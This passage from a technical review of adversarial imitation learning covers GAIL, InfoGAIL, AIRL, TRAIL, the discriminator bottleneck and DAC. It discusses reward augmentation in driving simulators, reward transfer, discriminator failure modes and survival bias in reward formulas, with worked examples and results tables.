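A simplified version shows how the swerve reduces the divergence from the experts. Each drive has two equally long stages, beside the other car and ahead of it. Half the experts stay on the left in both stages and half stay on the right, so each of the four combinations of stage and side takes up a quarter of their time. A learner that always stays on the right has a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.43 from the experts. If it swings left after overtaking on half of its drives, its split between left and right ahead of the other car matches the experts' exactly and the divergence falls to 0.22,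 with only the few frames of the swerve looking wrong.

A larger or better-trained discriminator would not remove this incentive, because the swerve brings the occupancies closer together. The discriminator also receives the previous two actions, but they cover too short a time to show on which side the car overtook. The code helps because it stays fixed for the whole drive. Once $Q$ associates one code with the right-hand side, a car driving under that code loses reward at every step it spends on the left. This links the stages of a drive, but only through the difference that the code captures, and within one code the discriminator still scores each step separately.

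### Where the longer drives came from

A separate experiment tested the training changes on a track with other cars. A person recorded 20 demonstrations of 500 frames each, driving as fast as possible without a collision. The hand-written term rewarded speed. The score was the average distance driven before a collision or the simulation's time limit.

| Method | Average distance | Share of human distance |
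|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 702 | 58% |
| GAIL | 914 | 76% |
| Full method without replay buffer | 1,031 | 86% |
| Full method without reward augmentation | 1,124 | 93% |
| Full method without Wasserstein objective | 1,178 | 98% |
| Full method | 1,227 | 102% |
| Human | 1,204 | 100% |

Although the paper labels the full method "InfoGAIL", none of these runs used a latent code. The gain of 312 in average distance over GAIL therefore comes from the training changes and the hand-written reward, and is not evidence for the mutual information term. The replay buffer mattered most, since removing it lowered the average distance by 196. Removing reward augmentation lowered it by 103, which left the car short of the human. The hand-written term also has an advantage in this test, because a faster car covers more distance before the time limit. Li, Song and Ermon report averages but no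 measure of spread, so the 2% lead over the human may be noise.

The same paper reports a failure in which the reward for avoiding collisions was too high, and the car responded to a vehicle ahead by turning repeatedly, which increased friction and slowed it dramatically. This fits poorly with the paper's description of reward augmentation as an incentive that does not interfere with imitation.

Whether a hand-written term interferes with imitation depends partly on what the experts do. If the term penalises only events that never occur in the demonstrations, the experts' occupancy remains the ideal solution, because it matches the demonstrations exactly and incurs no penalty. A reward for speed, however, can move the ideal solution away from the experts' behaviour. If the cost of departing from an expert's 60 km/h is $(v-60)^2/100$ and the hand-written reward is $0.1v$, the best speed is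 65 km/h, and any positive weight on speed gives a result above 60. The collision term does not move the ideal solution if the demonstrations contain no crashes, so the failure probably arose during training, before the learner reached that solution. A learner that cannot yet overtake safely may get more reward from braking by any available means than from imitating.

### Codes after InfoGAIL

InfoGAIL draws its code at random. When a simulation takes over from a recording of a real driver, a car that has been tailgating for five seconds may therefore receive the code for cautious driving. *Burn-In Demonstrations for Multi-Modal Imitation Learning* (Kuefler and Kochenderfer, 2017) introduced Burn-InfoGAIL, which infers the code from the driver's recorded behaviour. $Q$ predicts a code for each recorded step, and the most frequent prediction becomes the code for the rest of the drive.

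$Q$ now produces the labels that it later has to predict, so if it gives every driver the same code, its predictions are always right but carry no information. Training without a safeguard ended in this state, with perfect accuracy and codes unrelated to the true styles. Kuefler and Kochenderfer prevented this by adding a reward for using all the codes equally often, which assumes that the styles are equally common.

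They tested the method on an oval track with rule-based drivers in four styles: aggressive, passive, speeding and tailgating. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the codes and the true styles was 0.38 for Burn-InfoGAIL and 0.16 for InfoGAIL. A support vector machine trained with labels reached 0.95, so the styles were easy to distinguish with supervision. One code corresponded to aggressive driving and another to passive driving, while the other two fell somewhere between. GAIL kept to a driver's style for about ten seconds and then drifted towards the average.

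Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis later pointed out that InfoGAIL requires the designer to specify the number of styles. *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2025) argues that a fixed code like InfoGAIL's cannot represent an expert who changes approach during a task, and describes hierarchical versions of GAIL as one line of work on this problem.

The mutual information bound has also proved useful without a discriminator. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues, 2026) starts from a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into an action through repeated small corrections. Such a policy can learn several ways of doing a task from demonstrations, but reinforcement learning on a task reward often leaves it with only one. Longhini and colleagues freeze the policy and train a second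 network to choose the policy's noise according to a code. At first, the second network's reward measures only how well the visited states reveal the code, and the task reward is added later. In simulated robot tasks, this method matched or exceeded the success rate of standard fine-tuning and preserved more of the original variety. It needs no imitation reward because the demonstrations enter only through the frozen policy.

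### Penalties and bonuses in driver models

Reward augmentation spread in traffic simulation, where many learned cars share a road and one car's error disturbs the rest. Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior*, trained one policy on recordings from a Californian highway and gave it control of 100 cars at once. Their method, RAIL (reward augmented imitation learning), subtracts a penalty from the learned reward:

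$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} R & \text{for a collision,}\\ R & \text{for being at least 0.1 m off the road,}\\ R/2 & \text{for braking at 3 m/s}^2 \text{ or more,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If several events coincide, only the largest penalty applies. A smoother version starts to penalise the car half a metre from the road's edge, or at a braking rate of 2 m/s², so that a smaller penalty comes before the full one. The discriminator's score has no natural unit, so the demonstrations don't determine how large $R$ should be. A search between 0 and 5,000 led to 2,000 for the abrupt version and 1,000 for the smooth one.

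RAIL had fewer collisions, less off-road driving and less hard braking than the same method without penalties, as expected, since the penalties target those events. Stronger evidence for the method is that quantities with no penalty also moved closer to the human data, including the number of lane changes, the time gap to the car in front and the distribution of speeds. Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues trained three policies per setting and kept the best, so the comparison shows little about how reliably a training run succeeds. They name the absence of driving styles as a limitation. A later overview, *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues, 2020), presents both RAIL and Burn-InfoGAIL, but the experiments on styles still use rule-based drivers.

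Even a constant added to the reward can act as a hand-written reward. Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, use the reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which is negative whenever the discriminator rates a pair as more likely to come from the learner than from the expert. At $D = 0.2$, it is −1.39 per step. If the simulation ends at a collision, a car can then reduce its total penalty by crashing. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) adds 5 to every step to prevent this. The right constant depends on how good the discriminator is, so Konstantinidis and colleagues adjust it in every round to keep the average reward at a chosen target.

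In an existing driver model, replacing the fixed bonus of 5 with the adjusted one cut the share of vehicles in collisions from 1.38% to 0.70% on one dataset. The average error in final position after ten seconds rose from 8.5 to 9.1 metres, though the spread between training runs was nearly as large. On another dataset, collisions between vehicles fell from 1.09% to 0.67% with almost no change in position error. The best target was 33 on the first dataset and 9 on the second. With higher targets, cars survived more often but drove less like the recorded humans, a milder form of the failure in InfoGAIL.

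Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *DecompGAIL* that hand-written driving rewards introduce the designer's bias and may miss the complexity of human driving. They trace part of the trouble with learned rewards to the discriminator's inputs. If two neighbouring cars collide, a discriminator that receives the whole scene gives a low score to a third car that is driving well, because such scenes are rare in the recordings. Their discriminator therefore scores each car against the map and against each neighbour separately, and receives no information about how the neighbours interact with one another. A person still shapes this reward by choosing which relations count, but the network learns what realistic driving looks like within each one.

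DecompGAIL came first in the 2025 Waymo benchmark for simulated traffic, with a realism score of 0.7864. A model trained by reinforcement learning directly on the benchmark's score reached 0.7857. Both started from the same cloned model, which scored 0.7814. The learned reward did at least as well as optimising the hand-specified measure directly, though the difference was only 0.0007.

Hand-written driving rewards are also still used. *CoIRL-AD* (2025) combines an imitation term with a collision term, and *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses a reward made entirely of hand-written terms, which cover reaching the goal, collisions, leaving the road, speed, comfort and lane alignment. Many of the settings are drawn at random during training. The collision weight, for example, can be anywhere from 0 to 3. This is another way to produce varied driving. A designer names each dimension of style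 in advance, whereas with InfoGAIL a person has to watch the cars drive to find out what a code means.

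## What a trained discriminator has learned

A designer can reuse a hand-written reward to train a second agent or to retrain the first after the environment changes. A discriminator also assigns a number to each state and action, so in principle it could serve as a reward after imitation training ends. Whether this works depends on which differences between expert and learner it has learned to detect.

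In GAIL, successful imitation removes those differences. Once the occupancies of the expert and the imitator match, $D$ is one half at every state-action pair they visit, and a new agent trained on this constant reward has no reason to prefer one action over another. At pairs that neither visits, the formula for the best discriminator gives 0/0, so the output there depends on incidental details of training. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore considered GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward and changed its structure.

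### Separating the reward from the policy

Their method, AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning), puts the learner's own action probability into the discriminator:

$$\frac{D(s,a,s')}{1 - D(s,a,s')} = \frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\pi(a \mid s)},$$

where $s'$ is the next state and the left side is the odds that the step came from the expert. Training adjusts only $f$, since the policy's probabilities are known. When $D$ is one half, $\exp f$ must equal $\pi(a \mid s)$, which by then matches the expert's policy. If the expert brakes with probability 0.8 in some state and accelerates with probability 0.2, $D$ is one half for both actions, but $f$ is −0.22 for braking and −1.61 for accelerating. The expert's preference survives in $f$.

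The learner's reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. The second term, averaged over the policy's actions, is an entropy bonus, so the learner maximises $f$ while keeping its actions as random as it can.

This $f$ records which actions the expert favours in the training environment, and those depend on the environment as well as on the expert's goal. Ng, Harada and Russell had described the ambiguity in 1999. For any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a *potential*, the reward

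$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

leads to the same optimal policy as $r$. Over a whole trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs and leave only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which no action can change. Changing a reward in this way is known as *shaping*.

Fu and colleagues use a three-state example to show how a shaped reward can fail when the effects of actions change. From S, action $a$ leads to A and action $b$ leads to B, and from either the agent has to return to S. Returning from A gives a reward of +1 and returning from B gives −1. A shaped version gives the same rewards one step earlier, +1 for action $a$ and −1 for action $b$, and nothing for the return. Under either reward, the agent always chooses $a$. If the actions swap effects, so that $a$ leads to B and $b$ leads to A, an agent trained on the shaped reward still chooses $a$ and gets a true reward of −1 on every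 round trip. A reward attached to the states, +1 in A and −1 in B, would have led it to choose $b$.

AIRL therefore splits $f$ into two learned functions:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s).$$

The function $h$ can absorb the shaping, and only $g$ carries over to a new environment. If the true reward depends only on the state and the environment is deterministic, the optimal $f$ is $r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, where $V$ is the expected future return, including the entropy bonus. Matching the terms gives $g = r$ and $h = V$, each up to a constant.

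Matching the terms also requires that the environment link all its states. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links joins them. A chessboard on which a robot must move one square horizontally or vertically at every step fails this condition, because each square leads only to squares of the opposite colour. With $\gamma = 0.9$, adding 0.9 to the reward on white squares and subtracting 1 on black squares has no effect on the robot's behaviour, since it alternates colours whatever it does. On a board where the robot may also stand still, the altered reward could make it wait on a white square. Letting it stand still during the demonstrations would link the two colours and remove this ambiguity in the reward.

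### A changed maze and a disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random environments with 16 states, where the true reward was 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere. AIRL recovered this reward when $g$ depended only on the state. When $g$ could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped reward instead. An agent trained on that shaped reward under new dynamics did only slightly better than one acting at random.

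Two larger tests changed the environment after the reward had been learned. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a maze by going left around a wall in the demonstrations and right around it in the test. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, and then its two front legs were shrunk and disabled. The table gives average returns over five runs.

| What the test used | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
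|---|---|---|
| AIRL's reward, state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL's reward, state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL's policy, without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward worked almost as well as the true one. The ant trained on the state-only reward found a new gait, turning to face forward and crawling on its hind legs, but it scored less than half of what it did when trained on the true reward. The GAIL row is little evidence of how well discriminators work as rewards, because the old policy was not retrained in the new environment. AIRL with a state-action reward is a better comparison, because it also involved retraining and differed from the state-only version only in letting $g$ depend on the action as well as the state.

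In these two tests, only $h$ was a neural network. The part that transferred, $g$, was a linear function of the state, so it was a weighted sum, as in Abbeel and Ng's method, although nobody had picked its inputs for the task. Fu and colleagues also trained the discriminator on behaviour from the previous 20 iterations, because a reward fitted only to the latest policy can stop penalising the mistakes of earlier policies. A new agent makes those same mistakes when it starts training, so the reward still needs to penalise them.

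Restricting $g$ to the state hurts performance when no transfer is needed. On HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with a state-action reward and 892 with a state-only reward, while the expert scored 1,811.

### What behaviour can reveal about a reward

Later work questioned whether AIRL's conditions are the right ones. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the complaints: the linking condition is too idealised, the proof is unclear, and several later studies found poor transfer. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes cases that meet the linking condition but still do not yield the true reward. Both papers propose a different condition,

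$$\operatorname{rank}(P - I) = |\mathcal S| - 1,$$

where $P$ contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the expert's policy, $I$ is the identity matrix and $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. Zhang and colleagues prove that large, randomly drawn matrices meet this condition with high probability. They conclude that the failures come from the reinforcement learning algorithm rather than from AIRL, and recommend an on-policy algorithm for learning the reward and an off-policy one for retraining on it.

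That answer is incomplete. Suppose every action in every state leads to a state drawn uniformly at random. All states are linked and $P - I$ has the required rank, but the actions make no difference, so the expert's choices contain no information about the reward. $P$ averages over actions, so it doesn't show whether their effects differ. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a condition that takes this into account. A state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when only constant potentials produce a shaping term that is the same for every action. The condition fails in the random environment, where every potential produces such a term, and on the chessboard, where a potential with a different value for each colour does.

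Demonstrations from more than one environment can help identify the reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that no single experiment can rule out a constant reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume an entropy-regularised expert, who takes better actions more often and would act at random if indifferent. They prove that demonstrations from two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that two experts in suitably different environments can determine it exactly, provided no weighted sum of the features is constant.

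In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose where the expert demonstrates. The learner picks the environment expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In random mazes, this method did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. The learner often picked mazes whose goals were walled off. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that no reachable square was worth more than another.

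In a further test, each method was trained on 100 demonstrations from environments with 20 states, then tested on 1,000 unseen environments. The shortfall is the worst-case value, and smaller is better.

| Method | Environments used | Worst-case shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Learner chooses | Up to 10 | 0.126 |
| Cycling through all | 10 | 0.196 |
| Behavioural cloning | 1 | 0.200 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.244 |
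| GAIL's reward, retrained | 1 | 0.961 |

A reward learned in one environment transferred worse than a copied policy, so learning a reward does not by itself make behaviour transfer to new environments. GAIL's reward transferred worst by far. But these environments are tiny, and the other reward-learning methods used linear rewards.

### Reusing rewards in Arctic shipping

If the dynamics stay the same, shaping does no harm, and even GAIL's discriminator can be reused. In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) learned rewards from 3,186 voyages by cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. They froze each reward, trained a new agent on it from scratch, and counted how often the agent reached its destination. They also used average log-probability to measure how well each method predicted the next move of ships outside its training data.

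| Reward | Prediction | Reached destination |
|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | −1.90 | 9% |
| Weighted sum of features | −1.76 | 39% at its peak, then 18% |
| AIRL, no separate shaping term | −1.49 | 59% |
| GAIL's discriminator | −1.38 | 62% |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −1.43 | 81% |

GAIL's discriminator evidently still contained a preference, presumably because training had not made the learner indistinguishable from the expert. Its result had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points between runs.

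A reward can describe where ships go and still work poorly when an agent is trained to maximise it. The agent trained on the weighted sum learned to loiter in areas with high reward, but when a planner used the rewards directly, the weighted sum gave the most realistic routes. By a measure of the largest gap between two paths, those routes were 46 km from the real ones, compared with 947 km for AIRL's routes under the same planner.

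All the rewards in this study received the same 20 hand-picked inputs, including ice thickness, wind, distance to the goal and the ship's characteristics. The neural networks' advantage therefore came from combining these inputs in nonlinear ways, and the study doesn't show what a network would find without them.

### Irrelevant cues in camera images

A discriminator that receives camera images can distinguish expert from learner in many more ways, most of them unrelated to the task. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) describes how this spoils the reward. At first the learner fails to lift a block, and the discriminator can use that failure to identify the learner. As the learner improves, lifting distinguishes the two less and less, so training pushes the discriminator towards the differences that remain, such as image brightness. The learner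 then receives low rewards for things it cannot change.

The experimenters tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to lift a red block, using 100 human demonstrations. GAIL succeeded with early stopping, which restarts an episode once the learner seems to be succeeding, so that successful frames stay rare in the learner's data. When the experimenters added two irrelevant blocks, the discriminator memorised the 100 starting arrangements of the blocks and identified the expert's recordings perfectly.

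Two checks support this explanation. GAIL did much better when the learner's training episodes started from the same arrangements as the demonstrations. Żołna and colleagues also tested the discriminator on 25 new human demonstrations. Its output probabilities were below 0.5 for these but approached 1 for the demonstrations it had trained on, so it had learned to recognise particular recordings instead of competent lifting.

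Their remedy, TRAIL (task-relevant adversarial imitation learning), uses two extra sets of images, one from the expert and one from the learner, that differ only in irrelevant ways. The first ten frames of each episode usually serve, because the arm has hardly moved by then. If $G$ is GAIL's usual classification objective, the discriminator maximises

$$G(s_E, s_A) - \mathbf 1\big[\text{accuracy}(\hat s_E, \hat s_A) \ge \tfrac12\big]\; G(\hat s_E, \hat s_A),$$

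where $s_E$ and $s_A$ are ordinary frames from the expert and the learner, and $\hat s_E$ and $\hat s_A$ come from the two extra sets. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of the extra frames correctly, the second term trains it to do worse on them. Ignoring the starting arrangement then becomes part of its task.

The table shows the best average score in the first 12 hours of training, out of a maximum of 200. Image augmentation means random changes to brightness, colour, cropping and rotation.

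| Task | Image augmentation | GAIL with early stopping | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Yes | 165 | 155 |
| Lift | No | 115 | 165 |
| Lift with extra blocks | Yes | 30 | 180 |
| Lift with extra blocks | No | 5 | 10 |

The constraint let TRAIL succeed with the extra blocks, but only when combined with augmentation. In another test, the experimenters changed the gripper's colour in the expert's recordings, which worsened GAIL's performance but did not affect TRAIL's.

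TRAIL also reached the expert's level on four manipulation tasks, including stacking and insertion. An agent that had the same demonstrations and the true reward, which it received only when the task was complete, solved just the lifting task. A learned reward can be more useful for training than the true one because it can rise before the robot has succeeded.

The method still requires a person to make a judgement, but about frames rather than features. If the expert's first movements matter, the constraint teaches the discriminator to ignore them. A hand-specified reward has the opposite problem of responding to too little. A weighted sum of the gripper's distance to the red block and the block's height can't respond to the other blocks, so it wouldn't penalize an arm that knocked them off the table. This omission would not be apparent from its two weights.

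A smaller reward class helped even when its features were random. Żołna and colleagues built a discriminator on top of a fixed network with random weights, which made it harder for the discriminator to exploit the blocks' positions. With early stopping, this method beat behavioural cloning on the task with extra blocks, though TRAIL scored higher. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) instead trains the discriminator to rely more on features whose relationship with the expert label is stable across the data.

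### Limiting the discriminator's information

The *variational discriminator bottleneck* limits how much the discriminator can learn about each input, without specifying what it should ignore. Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, insert an encoder that turns each state $s$ into a random code $z$, and the discriminator receives only the code. Training keeps the average information in the code below a limit:

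$$\mathbb E_s\big[D_{KL}\big(E(z \mid s)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)\big] \le I_c.$$

Here $E(z \mid s)$ is the distribution of codes for state $s$, and $\mathcal N(0,I)$ is the standard normal distribution, which is the same for every state. If every state produced the same distribution of codes, the left side could be zero, and the code would contain no information about the state. Telling two equally common classes apart without error takes one bit, so a limit below one bit keeps the discriminator from becoming perfect. Peng and colleagues used a limit of 0.5 in their imitation experiments, enforced by a penalty whose weight adjusts automatically during training.

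*Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* includes a test of imitation from a video of a simulated character running. GAIL did not learn to run from the video, and neither did an agent with a hand-written reward for matching it pixel by pixel. GAIL with an information bottleneck in its discriminator did learn to run. Maps of the pixels that most affected this discriminator showed connected patches around the character, while the maps for GAIL without the bottleneck had less structure.

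The bottleneck also helped AIRL's reward transfer. Peng and colleagues learned rewards in two mazes, then used them to train new agents in mirror images of those mazes. In the simpler maze, which came from AIRL's own paper, AIRL averaged −15.3 and the bottleneck version −10.0, against −5.1 for the expert. A gradient penalty, which discourages abrupt changes in the discriminator's output, did slightly better by itself, at −9.1. In the harder maze, AIRL scored about zero with or without that penalty. Adding the bottleneck alone raised the score to 74, and adding both raised it to 157, about the same as the expert's 153. Because the bottleneck improved transfer in both mazes, AIRL's failures there were partly due to how the reward was fitted, regardless of what the theory says about whether it can be recovered.

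Limiting the amount of information doesn't ensure that the discriminator uses the right information. If the starting positions of some blocks separate expert from learner more easily than lifting does, encoding those positions is also the most efficient use of half a bit. Żołna and colleagues argue that strong general regularisation can even make the problem worse in such cases.

### A perfect ranking and poor play

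A policy can also fail to learn the task even when the discriminator responds to the right feature. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) studied a robot for Klask, a tabletop game in which each player uses a magnet under the board to move a peg and tries to knock a ball into the opponent's goal. The state consists of 12 numbers that give the positions and velocities of the ball and both pegs, and an action is a velocity for the robot's peg. They trained a policy with GAIL in simulation for about 5 million steps.

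The resulting agent drifted passively towards the centre. It ended 20% of its games against a copy of itself by putting its own peg in its own goal, compared with 16% for a cloned policy. But it outscored the cloned policy by about 1.4 goals to 1 when the two played each other. These figures come from one trained policy per method.

Sohm and colleagues tested what the discriminator had learned by varying only the distance between peg and ball in expert transitions and recording its output, $D$. The output fell steadily as the distance grew, with a Spearman rank correlation of −1.0, the strongest possible. But it moved only between 0.50 and 0.52, so a reward of $-\log(1-D)$ would vary from 0.69 to 0.74.

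The two findings are compatible because a rank correlation ignores the size of changes. Any curve that always falls gives −1.0, even if it is nearly flat, and a smooth network's output will often rise or fall steadily when a single input changes. The direction of the curve is therefore better evidence than the perfect score. A range of 0.05 is too small if other inputs change the reward much more. Its absolute size does not make it too small, because multiplying every reward by 20 would leave the best policy unchanged, apart from the effect of any entropy bonus.

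The expert's commands stayed within 0.2 metres per second, while the learner could go up to 1.0 and used exactly that maximum on 99.65% of steps. Sohm and colleagues note that the discriminator could have separated the two by action size alone, regardless of how they played. For this reason, they do not treat the narrow range as the proven cause of the poor play or as a fundamental limit of GAIL.

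Their other measurements complicate this explanation. A classifier that attributed every command above 0.2 to the learner would almost always be right by the end of training, but the discriminator's accuracy was only 55–60%. Its loss, about 0.68, was close to the 0.69 of a classifier that always outputs one half. The discriminator may have performed this poorly because the training procedure froze it whenever its accuracy on the learner's data passed 75%. A rerun with the same speed limit for both would show whether action size mattered.

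### Reading features off a discriminator

Sohm and colleagues propose using such a discriminator to choose features for a hand-written reward, even though its own output was a poor reward. A designer would vary one quantity at a time, see which ones the discriminator associates with the expert, and give those larger weights in the hand-written reward.

The Klask result is an encouraging check on the procedure, but the sweep only recovered a feature that a designer had already thought of. The expert was itself a reinforcement learning agent, and its training reward had included a term for how close the peg was to the ball. The paper doesn't report training an agent on a reward built from the sweep.

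Someone also had to decide to vary the distance between peg and ball. A designer can try each of 12 inputs and many of their combinations, but a camera image has far too many inputs for that. Like a weighted sum, a sweep covers only the features that someone thought to include.

A discriminator's response also depends on the learner it trained against. If the Klask discriminator had used action size, a sweep over speed would have suggested that good players move slowly, when the expert only had a lower speed limit. Abbeel and Ng's readable weights had the same defect, as their "middle lane" style showed. In both cases the numbers reflect differences between the expert and particular learners, and a designer who copied them into a permanent reward would be treating those differences as the expert's goals.

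The same experiments show how leaving a term out of a hand-written reward can affect behavior. Sohm and colleagues trained some agents from scratch on a reward of +10 for a goal scored and −10 for a goal conceded. These agents put their own peg in their own goal in 34% of games, and the reward had no term for this. With a longer reward, which included a penalty of 10 for that event and several terms for moving the ball well, it happened in 5% of games. The problem was visible in how the games ended, but not in the short reward's two weights.

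## Training stability and the amount of practice needed

A hand-written reward gives the same behaviour the same score throughout training, but a discriminator's scores change while the policy learns from them, so a policy can lose reward without getting any worse. In the lane example, the best discriminator gives a reward of 0.86 per step in the middle of the lane while the learner drives there less often than the expert, and 0.69 once the two match. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying in the middle forever has a return of 86 at first and 69 later.

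This matters most for algorithms that train a *critic*, a network $Q$ that predicts the return from a state-action pair. Training pulls each prediction towards the target

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\, Q(s',a'),$$

which is the immediate reward plus the critic's own discounted prediction for the next step. Using predictions as training targets in this way is called *bootstrapping*. With a fixed reward, only the second term moves during training. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, point out that in adversarial imitation both terms move. They tried the usual remedy for rewards of varying scale, which is to rescale returns using running statistics. It helped nowhere and clearly hurt on Hopper and Walker, probably because the statistics still contained rewards from outdated discriminators.

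A discriminator can also become too accurate. An untrained policy is easy to recognise, so $D$ soon falls close to zero on everything the learner does. If one action has $D = 0.001$ and a better one has $D = 0.002$, the reward $-\log(1-D)$ differs by only 0.001 between them, which gives the policy almost no learning signal. The reward $\log D$ would differ by 0.69. If the discriminator gives all the learner's actions the same score, no reward computed from $D$ can distinguish between them.

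When there are few demonstrations, the reward network may also memorise them, as Żołna and colleagues saw with their robot arm. Blondé and colleagues kept every twentieth state-action pair from ten demonstrations, about 500 pairs in all. A flexible network can place a narrow peak of high reward around each pair and give low reward everywhere else. Bootstrapping copies these peaks into the critic, and a policy trained to follow the critic's gradient then moves towards them. An on-policy method that adds up the rewards of a whole run is less affected, because each peak is combined with the rewards from hundreds of other steps.

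### Reusing old practice

The obvious way to reduce the millions of practice steps GAIL needs is to reuse steps instead of discarding them. Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), by Kostrikov and colleagues, stores every step in a replay buffer and trains both the discriminator and the policy from it. The policy learns with TD3, an off-policy algorithm with a critic. The buffer stores steps without rewards. The latest discriminator scores each step whenever it is drawn for training, so the rewards are up to date even when the steps are old.

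With four demonstrations per task, DAC overtook GAIL on every simulated control task within the first million steps. On one task, replacing GAIL's trust region update with PPO, a newer algorithm that is nearly on-policy, had only cut the number of steps from 25 million to about 10 million. So most of DAC's reduction in steps came from reusing past experience, not from a better on-policy update.

When old steps are reused, the discriminator separates the expert from a mixture of all past policies, of which the current policy is only a small part. Suppose the learner already matches the expert, but the buffer still reflects the old occupancies of 7 in the middle of the lane and 3 near the edge. The discriminator still gives a reward of 0.86 in the middle and 0.15 near the edge, which pushes the learner to avoid the edge more than the expert does. Weighting each old step by how likely the current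 policy is to produce it would correct this. Kostrikov and colleagues left out these weights because they are hard to estimate, and found that training worked well without them.

*Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets* (Blondé and Kalousis, 2019) introduced a similar method, SAM (sample-efficient adversarial mimic), at about the same time. SAM needed 10 to 100 times fewer practice steps than GAIL on five tasks, with four random seeds per experiment. It generally took more wall-clock time to train because it replaces practice with extra computation on stored experience, which is worthwhile for a physical robot but not for a fast simulator.

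*Prioritised replay*, a technique from ordinary reinforcement learning that draws surprising steps more often, kept SAM from learning reliably. Blondé and Kalousis suspect that it over-samples steps to which the discriminator has wrongly given a high reward. They found Pop-Art, a form of rescaling, useful, but the 2020 study found it useless or harmful in a later version of the same method.

### Rewards for staying alive

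The formula that turns $D$ into a reward can affect what the agent learns even before the discriminator has learned anything. The table gives the reward per step under three common formulas and the undiscounted total for surviving 1,000 steps when $D$ is stuck at one half.

| Reward | $D = 0.1$ | $D = 0.5$ | $D = 0.9$ | 1,000 steps at $D = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$, from GAIL | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 693 |
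| $\log D$ | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | −693 |
| $\log D - \log(1-D)$, from AIRL | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | 0 |

GAIL's reward formula is never negative, so an agent that stays upright receives a total reward of 693 whatever else it does. The second formula gives a penalty of the same size for staying upright, so the agent does best by ending the episode immediately. The third gives zero reward when the discriminator outputs one half, but early in training the reward is usually negative and favours ending the episode quickly, as with the cars that crashed to escape a penalty.

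Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper, where an episode ends when the body falls, using an untrained discriminator with its output fixed at 0.5. The agent used no demonstrations, yet it reached a return of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's, and beat behavioural cloning. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that a discriminator has learned anything about the expert.

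The same bias does harm where the expert finishes quickly. In a small example from their paper, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and only then to the goal. The best discriminator gives $D = 1/2$ for the step from 1 to 2, $D = 2/3$ for the step to the goal, and zero for the step back. With GAIL's formula and $\gamma = 0.99$, the expert's route earns

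$$0.69 + 0.99 \times 1.10 = 1.78,$$

while the detour earns

$$0.69 + 0 + 0.98 \times 0.69 + 0.97 \times 1.10 = 2.44.$$

The discriminator has correctly spotted the step back, but a reward of zero is no punishment when every other step pays.

### What happens after the end

The bias arises because the usual implementation counts everything after the end of an episode as worth exactly zero. DAC makes this value learnable. When an episode ends, the agent enters an *absorbing state*, which leads only to itself. An extra input to the networks is 1 in this state and 0 elsewhere, and all the other inputs are 0. The absorbing state appears in the expert's data as well as the learner's, so the discriminator scores it like any other. Ending an episode at step $T$ now brings

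$$r(s_T,a_T) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, r_{\text{abs}},$$

where $r_{\text{abs}}$ is the learned reward of the absorbing state.

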